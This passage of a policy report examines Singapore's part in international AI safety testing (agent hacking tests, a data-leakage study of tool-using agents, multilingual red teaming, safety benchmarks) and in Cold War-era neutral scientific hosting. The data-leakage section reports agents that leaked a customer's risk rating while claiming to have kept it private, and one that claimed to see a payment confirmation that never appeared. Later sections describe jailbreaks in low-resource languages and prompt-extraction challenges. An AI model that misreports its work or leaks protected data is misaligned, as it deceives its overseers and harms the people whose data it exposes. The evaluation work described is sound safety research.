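
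Britain's strand measured the hacking ability of two open-weight models. Testers from Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia used 119 puzzles in which an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The American government's testing centre had written the code for the harder set of puzzles but did not take part. The testers let each agent try every puzzle ten times and varied one setting at a time.

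Doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes. Repeating the attempts mattered more. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so with 39. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Singapore's strand had run each task only once per model and language, so its pass rates may have been partly luck.

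The British institute's public summary contradicts the full report on one result. In the full report, Seah and colleagues found that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E but not Model F. The summary reverses the two models. The full report is probably right, since its separate analyses agree, but the models are anonymous, so outsiders cannot rerun the test to check.

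### Twelve routine jobs

Singapore and South Korea then studied whether AI agents leak data when nobody is acting maliciously. They published their first results in January 2026, refined the tests, and reported again in June on a different set of models. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 scenarios, six from each institute.

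| Designed by | The agent's job | What it must protect |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Welcome new staff using their predecessors' files | Passwords, health details, a software access key |
| Singapore | Welcome new staff under a company data policy | Salaries and other personal data |
| Singapore | Arrange a meeting with another company and recap the last one | Internal notes about suing that company |
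| Singapore | Tell a pushy customer where his laptop is | Suppliers' names and prices |
| Singapore | Handle a refund request | The customer's internal risk rating |
| Singapore | Solve a technical problem or pass it to an engineer | Access tokens in old support records |
| South Korea | Report security flaws | Credentials and details of how to exploit the flaws |
| South Korea | Move software settings from a private to a public store | Production passwords and keys |
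| South Korea | Pass an important customer's request to two partners | Different details from each partner |
| South Korea | Book a flight and add it to a shared calendar | Passport, card and booking details |
| South Korea | Publish a progress report on a software project | Server details and users' data |
| South Korea | Write public help articles from support records | Customers' data and internal memos |

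Each institute built its own version of all 12 scenarios and ran them ten times on each of three large models, two closed and one open-weight, for a total of 360 runs per institute. In each run, the agent decided on a step, used a tool such as email or a database, read the result and continued. A fourth model played the user, who answered briefly and did not volunteer everything the agent needed.

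The same fourth model marked the complete log of each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria covered correctness, such as whether the agent had booked the meeting for the right time, and others covered safety, such as whether an email to the other company mentioned the possible lawsuit. If the agent never sent the email, the judge marked the safety criterion "not applicable", so that an agent could not score well on safety by doing nothing. This scoring distinguished unsafe agents from clumsy ones, which the 2025 exercise had not done.

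The table adds together the two institutes' scenarios. It shows the share of runs that met every criterion.

| Model | Tested by | Fully correct | Fully safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | Singapore | 54% | 49% | 19% |
| A (closed) | South Korea | 56% | 49% | 18% |
| B (closed) | Singapore | 66% | 81% | 48% |
| B (closed) | South Korea | 51% | 77% | 33% |
| C (open-weight) | Singapore | 57% | 46% | 21% |
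| C (open-weight) | South Korea | 47% | 43% | 23% |

Singapore left out 17 runs that hit its step limit. South Korea had no such runs, but its "fully safe" shares leave out 25 runs in which no safety criteria applied. Even the best model did the whole job safely and correctly less than half the time. Most failures were partial, since the agents met between 74% and 100% of the criteria in each group of scenarios. But a single leaked password can be serious, so the stricter count is probably more useful to a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its mailbox.

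Some agents completed their tasks correctly but unsafely. In Singapore's runs of the laptop scenario, Models A and C met every correctness criterion but broke at least one safety criterion each time. In a refund case, an agent noted that it must not reveal the customer's risk rating, included the rating in its message to the customer, and then reported that it had kept the rating private. In another run, an agent claimed to have seen a payment confirmation that never appeared, and added the unconfirmed flights to a calendar. A tester who read only the agents' final statements would have missed both failures.

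The two institutes' safety figures were close for every model, and both found Model B the safest. They disagreed about ability, with Singapore ranking Model B first and South Korea ranking Model A first. Baek and colleagues stress the differences, which show how hard it is to reproduce results even after two teams have agreed on the scenarios. The agreement about which agent handled data best is still encouraging because the teams used separate software, although a lead as large as Model B's is easier to confirm than a narrow one.

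People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 96% in South Korea's. In the January version they had disagreed on about 18% of safety criteria, according to Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). Better criteria probably helped, and the change of models may have too. The simulated user was less reliable. It sometimes invented booking details, and in about 5% of Singapore's runs it started acting like an assistant.

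No one outside the two institutes knows which models they tested. Withholding the names is standard practice in the network's recent exercises, and it makes the results less useful to buyers. But it may suit Singapore, which never has to announce whether an American or a Chinese product leaked more.

### Whether the network helps or harms a convener

Membership in the network could harm Singapore's standing as a neutral convener, because the network includes the United States and many of its allies but not China. Singapore's institute also has a separate safety agreement with Britain, which covers research, international norms, exchanges between institutes and testing, according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. It has no comparable published agreement with a Chinese institute.

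The network's guidance also builds on a document by NIST. Singapore is proposing an international standard on testing and accrediting testing firms. If the network's methods entered international standards through Singapore, Chinese experts could fairly complain that the ten members had settled the main questions before consulting them. A Chinese developer might also wonder whether weaknesses it discussed with Singapore's testers would reach the American or British government.

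The first argument for membership is that it builds Singapore's technical competence. Its safety institute found an error in its scoring because two other teams compared their logs with the institute's, and by 2026 it could help design and run a demanding test of agents. A host that understands the work can write a better agenda and is harder for either side to mislead. Membership also gives Singapore regular contact with American testers, who sent nobody to the 2026 exchange.

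Much of the network's work is open to China. Its members publish their methods, and Singapore has put its testing software and some of its scenarios online. Canada's institute argued in a paper for the network that testers should share as much as possible but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about weapons and successful ways around safeguards. A Chinese laboratory can therefore use most of what Singapore learns about methods through the network, though it has no say in what the members write.

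The attendance figures favour the defenders of Singapore's membership in the network, since Singapore belonged to it before both exchanges and Chinese organisations still had more contributors at the second than at the first. Chinese institutions evidently did not treat membership as a reason to stay away. This does not show that membership attracted them, and they might object more strongly if the network began testing Chinese models by name or setting rules for market access.

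The benefit to China is still mostly potential, because there is no public example of Singapore bringing Chinese testers into work that began in the network. Singapore could offer a CnAISDA member the test design it used with South Korea. Each side would build its own version of the scenarios, run them on open-weight models that both can download, and compare scores. Neither would have to hand over a model, and the sensitive data in the scenarios would be invented salaries and passwords.

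## Safety testing in Asian languages as a speciality

Besides the safety institute, several public bodies in Singapore test models in different languages and cultures. Singapore has four official languages (English, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil), and many Singaporeans also speak Singlish, a creole that mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in one of these other languages.

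### Why safety in English does not carry over

Language models learn from text, and there is far more English online than Tamil, Thai or Khmer. Developers then train models to refuse harmful requests, again using mostly English examples. Some of this training carries over to other languages, but a model can fail to recognise harmful intent in a language it handles less well. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) reports that in 2023, harmful requests in languages with little training data got past the safeguards of GPT-4, a model now long out of date, 79% of the time.

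A model's weak ability in a language also makes its safety harder to measure. When a tester asked one model in Telugu about a stranger's parents, the answer drifted into English and ended with the birthplace of an American film star. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests of free-form answers in languages a model handles poorly often confuse safety failures with grammatical ones.

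Cultural differences cause separate mistakes in safety filters, the programs that screen messages to and from a model. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Singaporean who talks of wanting to "jump down MRT track", meaning the metro line. Local readers know this as a common way to express frustration, but most filters treat it as a serious sign of self-harm. Filters also miss messages that break local taboos their English training didn't cover.

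Local people do not always agree with one another either. Insulting the Thai royal family is a crime in Thailand. Criticising it is legal, but some Thais still find it improper. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) had four people label each item in *SEA-SafeguardBench* as safe or unsafe. The labellers disagreed more on cultural subjects than on general ones. The team added a third label, "sensitive", for items without a clear majority.

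### A poem that is free to copy in Canada

Translating an English test is the cheapest way to test a model in another language, but even an accurate translation can be a bad test. The network of safety institutes learned this when its Canadian member prepared a Cantonese test of whether models help people infringe copyright. Software translated the English questions, and a native speaker corrected them.

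One question concerned T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and his work has been free to copy in Canada since 1 January 2016. The Canadian team judged answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so it was acceptable for a model to help someone copy the poem. Refusing would have been unhelpful, but the original marking scheme would have counted it as good behaviour. The same Cantonese sentence would still work as a test in Britain, where the copyright runs to the end of 2035.

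A local writer would start from the harm. She might ask what Cantonese speakers in Vancouver would want to copy, choose the lyrics of a recent Hong Kong pop song, and phrase the request the way people speak. Her question would measure the right thing, but it would no longer match the English one, so a tester could not tell whether a different score came from the language or the new subject.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), from the Korea AI Safety Institute and the American company Scale AI, gets around this difficulty by using four versions of each of 670 requests, in English or Korean and with American or Korean institutions and places. Comparing the four versions shows whether the language or the setting changes a model's behaviour. This method takes more work from expert translators, who also had to rewrite the marking criteria.

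### The network's multilingual exercise

Singapore announced the exercise in February 2025 as a joint report with Japan, according to CADE's *Singapore unveils new AI governance initiatives to strengthen global safety standards*. Singapore led it, built the annotation guide and ran the tests on its Moonshot toolkit. Japan's National Institute of Informatics supplied 48 of the questions and ran the Japanese tests independently. Every other member of the network except the United States took part.

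*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes used 699 questions on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to manipulation. They tested in English and translated all or some of the questions into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

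People at each institute judged whether the answers were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. On average, 85% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 74% of the other's. Scores in other languages were mostly a little lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of it. Resistance to manipulation was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. English answers did worse on privacy, scoring about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

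There was a gap, but it was modest and did not always favour English. The differences between languages are also uncertain, because the team used a single run per language and most languages had few annotators.

The exercise also compared human graders with a third language model that marked the same answers. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Farsi, 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean. In English, Malay, Cantonese and Kiswahili they disagreed on 5% or less. Japanese has far more training data than Kiswahili, so a shortage of data can't be the main cause of the disagreement.

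Most often, the model opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one Japanese-style question, for example, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named neighbour's hair. The model gave practical conditions for a successful test and advised consulting a lawyer. The machine grader accepted this because of the warning, while the human grader thought the answer encouraged the act. An institute that relied on the machine grader alone would have overestimated how safe the model was.

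Because of this experience, the network used two machine graders in its later test of AI agents, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), but adding the second one did not solve the problem.

### Two red-teaming challenges

IMDA has twice brought people from across Asia to Singapore for red teaming. The first challenge, in November and December 2024, was about cultural stereotypes and set the pattern for the second.

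According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine countries, took part in person, and 308 people from seven countries later took part online. Each national team first listed the biases that mattered most in its country. India's team, for instance, added caste. The testers then posed as ordinary users of four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, AI Singapore's regional model. Annotators confirmed 1,335 biased answers from the in-person event, 86% of them in reply to a single message.

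Regional languages accounted for 69% of the confirmed cases of bias and English for 31%. Failure rates cannot be calculated from these shares without the number of attempts in each language. IMDA also acknowledges that some testers may have been better at provoking bias in their first language.

The second challenge allowed a better comparison. IMDA (2026) reports that more than 80 people from 14 countries met from 19 to 21 January 2026 and tried to make seven simulated applications reveal hidden text. They attempted the same tasks in English and in a regional language. This time IMDA counted the attempts and sorted them into four kinds of attack.

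| Kind of attack | Leaks in English | Leaks in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 48% | 59% |
| Based on how models divide text into units | 22% | 53% |
| Social and cultural | 38% | 26% |
| Based on the framing of the task | 46% | 47% |

The results only partly support the claim that regional languages are less safe. Two of the gaps are large, one is negligible, and in the social and cultural category English did worse. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* quotes an IMDA official who said that safeguards that look robust in English "can quietly fail" in other languages. This is consistent with the table, since she did not say that they always fail.

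The percentages also have limitations. The same people tried the same tasks in both languages, so solving a task in one language would have helped them solve it in the other. The applications were simulations, and some were easy by design. The challenge used only two models, Google's Gemma 3 and a version of SEA-LION built on Gemma, so the figures may not hold for other families of models.

### Benchmarks made in Singapore

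Red teaming is slow and expensive, so Singapore has also built test sets that anyone can reuse. RabakBench, by Chua and colleagues at the government's technology agency and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, tests safety filters. The team collected Singlish comments from local web forums, added examples written to be difficult, and translated them all into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, trying to keep each message as offensive as the original. The benchmark has 1,341 messages in each of the four languages.

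The team scored 13 filters by F1, which here penalises both missed harmful messages and false alarms. Five of them show the range:

| Filter | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3Guard | 79 | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | 82 | 87 | 82 | 77 |
| WildGuard | 79 | 69 | 39 | 2 |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | 67 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Google's Perspective | 38 | 50 | 24 | 1 |

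A score of 1 or 2 means that a filter missed nearly everything. WildGuard, which averaged 86 on English tests, handled Singlish fairly well but was almost useless in Tamil. A company in Singapore that tested its filter only in English or Singlish could unknowingly leave its Tamil-speaking customers unprotected.

RabakBench can expose a bad filter, but a high score does not prove that a filter is good. About 77% of its messages are unsafe, so by the usual formula a filter that flagged every message would score about 87, as high as the best result in the table. Three commercial language models, one of them OpenAI's, also chose the labels by majority vote, and their agreement with human experts was substantial but not perfect (0.70, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance).

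SEA-SafeguardBench covers more of the region. Tasawong and colleagues, most of them from AI Singapore, Google and a Thai research institute, collected 13,830 requests and 7,810 answers in English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Native speakers corrected translated English tests for one part and wrote requests about local subjects, such as festivals and public figures, for another. The third part concerns taboos in particular countries, and a filter can't judge it without information about them.

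Every item also exists in English, so the team could separate the effect of language from the effect of culture. On a 100-point scale of how well a filter ranks harmful items above safe ones, filters scored 5 to 6 points lower on average in the regional languages than in English. They did well on locally written requests when the intention was obvious, but on requests about taboos they scored about 36 points lower than on the translated tests. That drop was the same in English, so unfamiliar customs hurt the filters' performance much more than the change of language did.

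The 36 points probably overstate the difference. On this scale, a filter that guesses at random scores roughly the share of harmful items in the test. The taboo set contains more "sensitive" items, and Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive requests as safe, which lowers every filter's score. They counted sensitive answers as harmful, which should raise the scores, but scores for answers still dropped by 21 points. A large cultural gap therefore remains after allowing for the scoring.

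### SEA-LION and its borrowed foundations

SEA-LION gives AI Singapore a model of its own to test and improve. AI Singapore built recent versions by training another developer's open-weight model further on Southeast Asian text. The version in the 2024 challenge was based on Google's Gemma 2, and version 4, in the 2026 challenge, was based on Gemma 3. In November 2025 the press reported that AI Singapore had moved to Alibaba's Qwen as the base for a new model. If so, it added a Chinese base and kept the American one, because the 2026 challenge still used the Gemma version two months later.

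It is unclear how much the regional training adds to safety. When Tasawong and colleagues used the models as filters, SEA-LION and plain Gemma scored almost the same on requests, averaging 84.2 and 83.8. When they told three models to consider the norms of the country concerned, SEA-LION gained 7.3 points on requests in regional languages about taboos, while GPT-4o lost 1.5 and Llama 3.3 lost 2.7. They attribute the gain to the regional text SEA-LION was trained on, but they did not give plain Gemma the same instruction, so part of the gain may come from Gemma itself.

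AI Singapore has also used local data to train a filter for eight languages. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents the filter, argues that machine translation performs poorly in many Southeast Asian languages and leaves out local subjects such as food, traditions and history.

AI Singapore can replace the base model while keeping its data and tests, which fits Singapore's habit of hedging. But the country's independence is limited, because a regional model starts with whatever its American or Chinese developer trained into it, including that developer's idea of a safe answer.

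### Whether this is a good niche for a middle power

Supporters of specialising in language testing can argue that the large laboratories neglect the work, that it needs local people, and that it threatens neither Washington nor Beijing. IMDA's report on the first challenge adds that nobody can test every language alone, so countries need a consistent method that lets them rely on each other's results. A country that can bring others together therefore has a useful role, even if its own share of the languages is small.

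The laboratories may not neglect Asian languages for long. The two best filters on RabakBench came from Alibaba and OpenAI, not from a Southeast Asian developer. Lee and colleagues tested models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that they generally gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English. When asked directly for harmful content, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open-weight models were less safe. Lee and colleagues also discuss other Korean benchmarks, on which locally adapted requests drew more harmful answers, partly because they covered different subjects or used images.

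Korean is the language of a rich market, though, so results in Korean are weak evidence about Khmer or Lao. Developers will probably fix safety problems first in the languages that bring in the most customers. They can also download Singapore's public benchmarks and use them to improve their models, which would help users but shrink this niche. Singapore would then be left with small languages and local taboos, for which it has few experts of its own.

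The need for local people is the best-supported claim. Tasawong and colleagues hired 50 annotators but found nobody qualified for Brunei, Cambodia, Laos or East Timor. The 2026 challenge had teams from Brunei, Cambodia and Laos because, through IMDA's contacts, a ministry or institute in each country nominated them.

Other countries have stronger claims to specialise in testing particular languages. Japan has its own AI safety institute and wrote some of the joint exercise's questions. South Korea also has an institute, as well as several national models and a study by Lee and colleagues that was more carefully designed than most of Singapore's. India has many times more Tamil speakers than Singapore, and in early 2025 the government's IndiaAI programme was considering its own red-teaming exercise in languages beyond Hindi. Singapore is better placed to connect these projects than to compete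 with them.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls the multilingual exercise "extractive collaboration". Kenya marked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis, but it did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the tests. The criticism is fair about who made the decisions, but Kenya can now run the tests itself if it has the staff and computing power, because the questions and toolkit are public. Letting partners take turns choosing the models in a joint exercise would address the criticism better.

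The claim that language testing threatens neither power is fairly well supported. Two of the four models tested in 2024 were American, and each team tested three, so every team, including one from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, tested at least one American model. Nobody seems to have objected. By 2026 Washington had blacklisted the academy, and Concordia AI nominated the Chinese testers instead.

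Cultural tests involve politics, however. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI plan called for removing diversity, equity and inclusion from the American standards agency's risk framework, so officials in Washington might regard a test for stereotypes as partisan. Tests for taboos could instead encourage censorship. Tasawong and colleagues told annotators that a safe text must suit a country's traditions and regulations. Under that rule, a model would score better for censoring its users in a country that bans criticism of its government. The 2026 challenge avoided both problems by testing for data leaks, which no government defends.

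Even a successful speciality would cover only a small part of AI safety. Like AI Verify, most of these tests provide little information about the most serious risks. Bengio and colleagues sort the 2026 research priorities into seven policy fields, none of which is about language.

Language does matter for one grave risk, that a model will help someone with a weapon. Of Lee and colleagues' 1,235 requests, 389 concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats. Someone seeking such help can ask in any language, so a closed model's safeguards are only as good as they are in its weakest one. With an open-weight model, the same person could remove the safeguards in every language at once. Testing for dangerous answers in Asian languages is therefore most useful for closed models, although these had the smallest gap in the Korean study.

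## Cold War neutral hosts of scientific and arms-control talks

Singapore does its own technical work, but the neutral countries that hosted American and Soviet experts during the Cold War mostly did not. Switzerland, Austria and Finland had no nuclear weapons and few specialists in them. They provided a place both sides would travel to, buildings and sometimes money. Four cases show how much such hosts could contribute and how much depended on the visitors.

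### Pugwash and its paymasters

In July 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and thinkers published a manifesto that warned of the dangers of the hydrogen bomb and urged scientists from East and West to meet. Two years later 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, gathered in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, according to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018). Canada belonged to NATO, so the first host country was not neutral. Russell cared more that the conference itself look independent, and the scientists came as individuals.

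Their funding soon threatened that independence. The steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who owned the estate where they met, paid for three of the first five conferences. Many Americans came to see his anti-war activities as pro-Soviet, and the small committee that ran Pugwash broke with him. A private Austrian foundation paid most of the costs of two meetings in Austria in 1958 and 1959, when the government wanted the country to become a hub of nuclear diplomacy. In the 1960s the host country's academy of sciences usually paid. The organisers also saved on travel by meeting just before or after large scientific conferences, as Singapore did in 2025.

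The Pugwash committee chose the guests, who talked in private and published a statement afterward. Attendance grew to 175 by 1962. In 1967, less than two years after independence, Singapore was represented at a regional Pugwash meeting in Melbourne.

The scientists were less independent than the rules implied. Communist governments sent official delegations, and the Chinese government controlled its scientists closely. According to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, in the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of a government advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. At other times, American participants stayed in close touch with the White House, which made foreign colleagues take them more seriously.

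Pugwash reached no binding agreements, so its effects are hard to measure. Its clearest contributions were ideas that governments later took up, including some about detecting nuclear tests.

### Detecting nuclear tests, Geneva 1958

In spring 1958 Dwight Eisenhower proposed a technical meeting on whether instruments could detect secret nuclear tests, and Nikita Khrushchev accepted. The Conference of Experts met at the UN's European headquarters in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Governments chose and paid for the delegates, who came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada on the Western side and the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania on the Eastern side. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories led the Western experts, and the geophysicist Yevgeny Fyodorov led the Eastern ones. The Soviet delegation also included an experienced diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

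The experts considered sound waves in the air, radioactive debris, radio pulses, and seismic waves in the ground one at a time. They agreed on what each method could detect before combining the methods into one system.

Underground tests were the hardest to identify because they look like earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so the first movement at every seismic station is away from the source. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the first movement is outward at some stations and inward at others. A clear inward first movement at even one station therefore rules out a bomb. With a small event, however, background noise can hide the first movement.

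The experts proposed about 170 control posts on land and ten on ships, with on-site inspections when instrument readings were inconclusive. They thought this network could detect atmospheric tests down to about 1 kiloton and most underground tests down to about 5 kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban, and talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing for almost three years.

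The technical agreement broke down much sooner. New seismic data from American underground tests that autumn suggested that the network would work well only above about 20 kilotons. American physicists also calculated that a country could cheat by setting off an explosion in a large cavern to muffle it. The Soviet government resented reopening a question it considered settled.

The number of inspections became the main dispute. American and Soviet scientists tried to narrow the gap at the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962 by jointly suggesting sealed, automatic seismic stations that would need fewer foreign staff. That December, Khrushchev offered John F. Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year, but Kennedy's government wanted at least seven inspections.

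The three powers agreed on a narrower treaty in July 1963, after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, and signed it on 5 August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each country could detect with its own instruments from outside the others' territory. It left out underground tests, the only setting where the experts' agreement had failed. The Geneva conference thus helped to determine what the treaty covered, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave the leaders a much stronger motive to sign it.

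### Missile talks in Helsinki and Vienna

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969 and alternated between Helsinki, which Moscow had favoured, and Vienna, which Washington preferred. Finland and Austria supplied premises and security but took no part in the bargaining.

These were official talks. Gerard Smith, head of the American arms control agency, negotiated with Vladimir Semyonov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Each government paid for its own delegation, which included generals and a few scientists. The Soviet military kept secrets even from its own civilian delegates, and one Soviet general reportedly asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of them.

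Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two resulting agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile-defense sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each side would check compliance by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

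The hosts provided a steady routine over seven sessions and two and a half years but had little influence on the terms. Even the delegations did not settle everything. In May 1971, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's security adviser, and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, broke a deadlock through private talks in Washington that Smith had not known about.

### How scientists' ideas reached governments

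The argument for limiting missile defence is that it can speed up an arms race. If one country can shoot down most incoming missiles, its rival may fear a first strike that it could not retaliate against, and build more missiles.

American strategists worked out this argument around 1960. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) describes an arms-control seminar at Harvard and MIT that brought together the economist Thomas Schelling, the electrical engineer Jerome Wiesner, Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy. Wiesner and Bundy were soon advising Kennedy. The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued in a 1992 article that such people formed an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and whose advice governments accept. In his account, they first persuaded their own government, and the idea then spread to Moscow through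 negotiations and private contacts.

Evangelista concentrates on the Soviet side. Soviet scientists at Pugwash did not at first accept the argument about retaliation, and their American colleagues worked hard to persuade them. Moscow's official position changed. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, told Lyndon Johnson that defensive weapons saved lives and did not cause the arms race, but five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty.

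The two political systems also gave scientists different ways to influence policy. Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave some privileged access, so a few well-placed people could be enough. In the United States, scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention, though they could also appeal to Congress and the public.

The most direct Soviet evidence of Pugwash's influence is a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group. He said Pugwash proposals had contributed to the test ban, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and three other agreements. However, he wrote the report to justify continued government support for the group, so he had a strong reason to exaggerate.

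Sceptics think that leaders made these agreements because it suited them, and that the scientists followed political interest. By 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal nuclear forces, and both wanted to limit the cost of new ones. Nixon's own missile defence had barely survived in the Senate that August, so he was trading away something he might have lost anyway. Kraft and colleagues also point out that Soviet scientists could attend Pugwash only because of the thaw after Stalin's death.

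There is a similar dispute about the end of the Cold War. Abrams (2001), reviewing Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, contrasts its argument with the conservative view that Ronald Reagan's military spending forced Moscow to give way. Abrams finds the case for the scientists' influence strong, but claims only that their work partly explains Mikhail Gorbachev's decisions. The publisher's summary of the book acknowledges that many observers consider their influence negligible.

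The sceptics better explain the timing of the agreements, while Adler and Evangelista explain more of the content. A wish to save money could have led to a limit on offensive missiles alone. Scientists helped explain why the agreements should also cover defences, although saving money was another reason to limit them. Private experts had a more visible effect in 1986, when American seismologists, working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This showed that Moscow would accept foreign monitoring on its territory, which its diplomats had resisted for decades.

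### An East–West institute outside Vienna

Unlike Pugwash and the Geneva experts, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) avoided weapons and studied problems that rich countries on both sides shared, such as energy, pollution and running large organisations. *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) traces the institute to 1966, when Johnson approved the idea as a way to build bridges to the Soviet bloc. Bundy, who had left the White House for the Ford Foundation, began the negotiations. His Soviet counterpart was Jermen Gvishiani, a senior science official and Kosygin's son-in-law.

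The talks lasted six years, largely because West Germany opposed full East German membership of international bodies, while the Soviet government wanted to raise East Germany's standing. The negotiators resolved this by making IIASA non-governmental. Its members were academies and similar organisations, so no government had to recognise another by joining. Twelve of these organisations signed the charter in London in October 1972.

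That form also helped decide where the institute would go. American academics ranked Vienna low because it had fewer researchers than London or Paris, while the Soviet side liked its neutrality, low costs and proximity. France offered Fontainebleau, but renovation costs kept rising, and the French would grant tax privileges only under a formal agreement between governments. The United States and West Germany would not sign one alongside an East German member. Austria offered the privileges without such an agreement, as well as a cheaper site at Laxenburg, outside Vienna, so money and legal flexibility mattered at least as much as neutrality.

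The founders balanced control between the two blocs. The American and Soviet members each paid a third of the planned budget of US$3 million, and the other ten members shared the rest, about US$100,000 each. The director was an American and the council's chairman a Soviet. Under the voting rules, either bloc could stop a decision. Everyone worked in English because Gvishiani insisted on it.

Howard Raiffa, a Harvard professor and the institute's first director, kept its research open. The institute did no confidential work, and he never locked his office, so there was little for spies to find. Some members wanted to approve publications in advance but instead accepted a note saying that the views were the authors' own, much like the disclaimer in the Singapore Consensus. In 1974 the council rejected a summer exercise on the law of the sea because it was too close to ongoing negotiations.

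IIASA led to cooperation between American and Soviet researchers. James Vaupel, an American demographer, and Anatoli Yashin, a Soviet mathematician, met there in 1981 and wrote at least 13 papers together before they left. But McDonald found little evidence that what people learned about one another at IIASA systematically influenced policy in any member country.

### The crisis of 1982

The Reagan administration preferred to pressure Moscow rather than build ties with it. Its 1982 budget halved funding for the National Science Foundation's international division, and the foundation chose to stop funding IIASA, citing other priorities, poor research and a lack of Soviet reciprocity. Congress restored the money for that year, but the administration removed it again from the 1983 budget and added national security to its reasons.

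A spying allegation had made IIASA easier to attack. In 1981 a British magazine claimed that Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of the institute's external relations, was involved in spying related to North Sea oil. He denied it but resigned at once to protect the institute.

The US National Academy of Sciences, the institute's American member, reviewed classified documents and told the White House in March 1982 that it wanted to stay. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, replied that the government was withdrawing completely, citing Soviet abuse of the institute and martial law in Poland. The Academy then gave notice that it would leave at the end of the year.

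Because IIASA was non-governmental, another American organisation could take the Academy's place. A group of former officials, researchers and past directors had begun planning the change in December 1981, and the administration and the Academy promised not to oppose it. Raiffa approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private learned society in Massachusetts, which took over the membership on 1 January 1983. It raised US$1.15 million from private sources for that year, 57% of the American dues. Some companies that had funded industrial projects at the institute helped keep the membership going.

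The Soviet member almost left too. Officials in Moscow saw no reason to pay if Washington did not, and they decided at a high level to leave. Gvishiani persuaded his superior, Guri Marchuk, that they should stay, and Marchuk persuaded Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and soon to be the Soviet leader. The Soviet side stayed and paid as much in 1983 as it had owed in 1982.

IIASA survived, but at a cost:

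- Britain's Royal Society withdrew, and the body that hoped to replace it could not find the money, so British membership ended.
- By 1987 the American member was paying about half of what it owed, and most Eastern European members had cut their payments in Western currency to match.
- The industrial programme closed.
- When Washington began to allow funding for single projects, security checks helped to stretch each review to 14 or 15 months.

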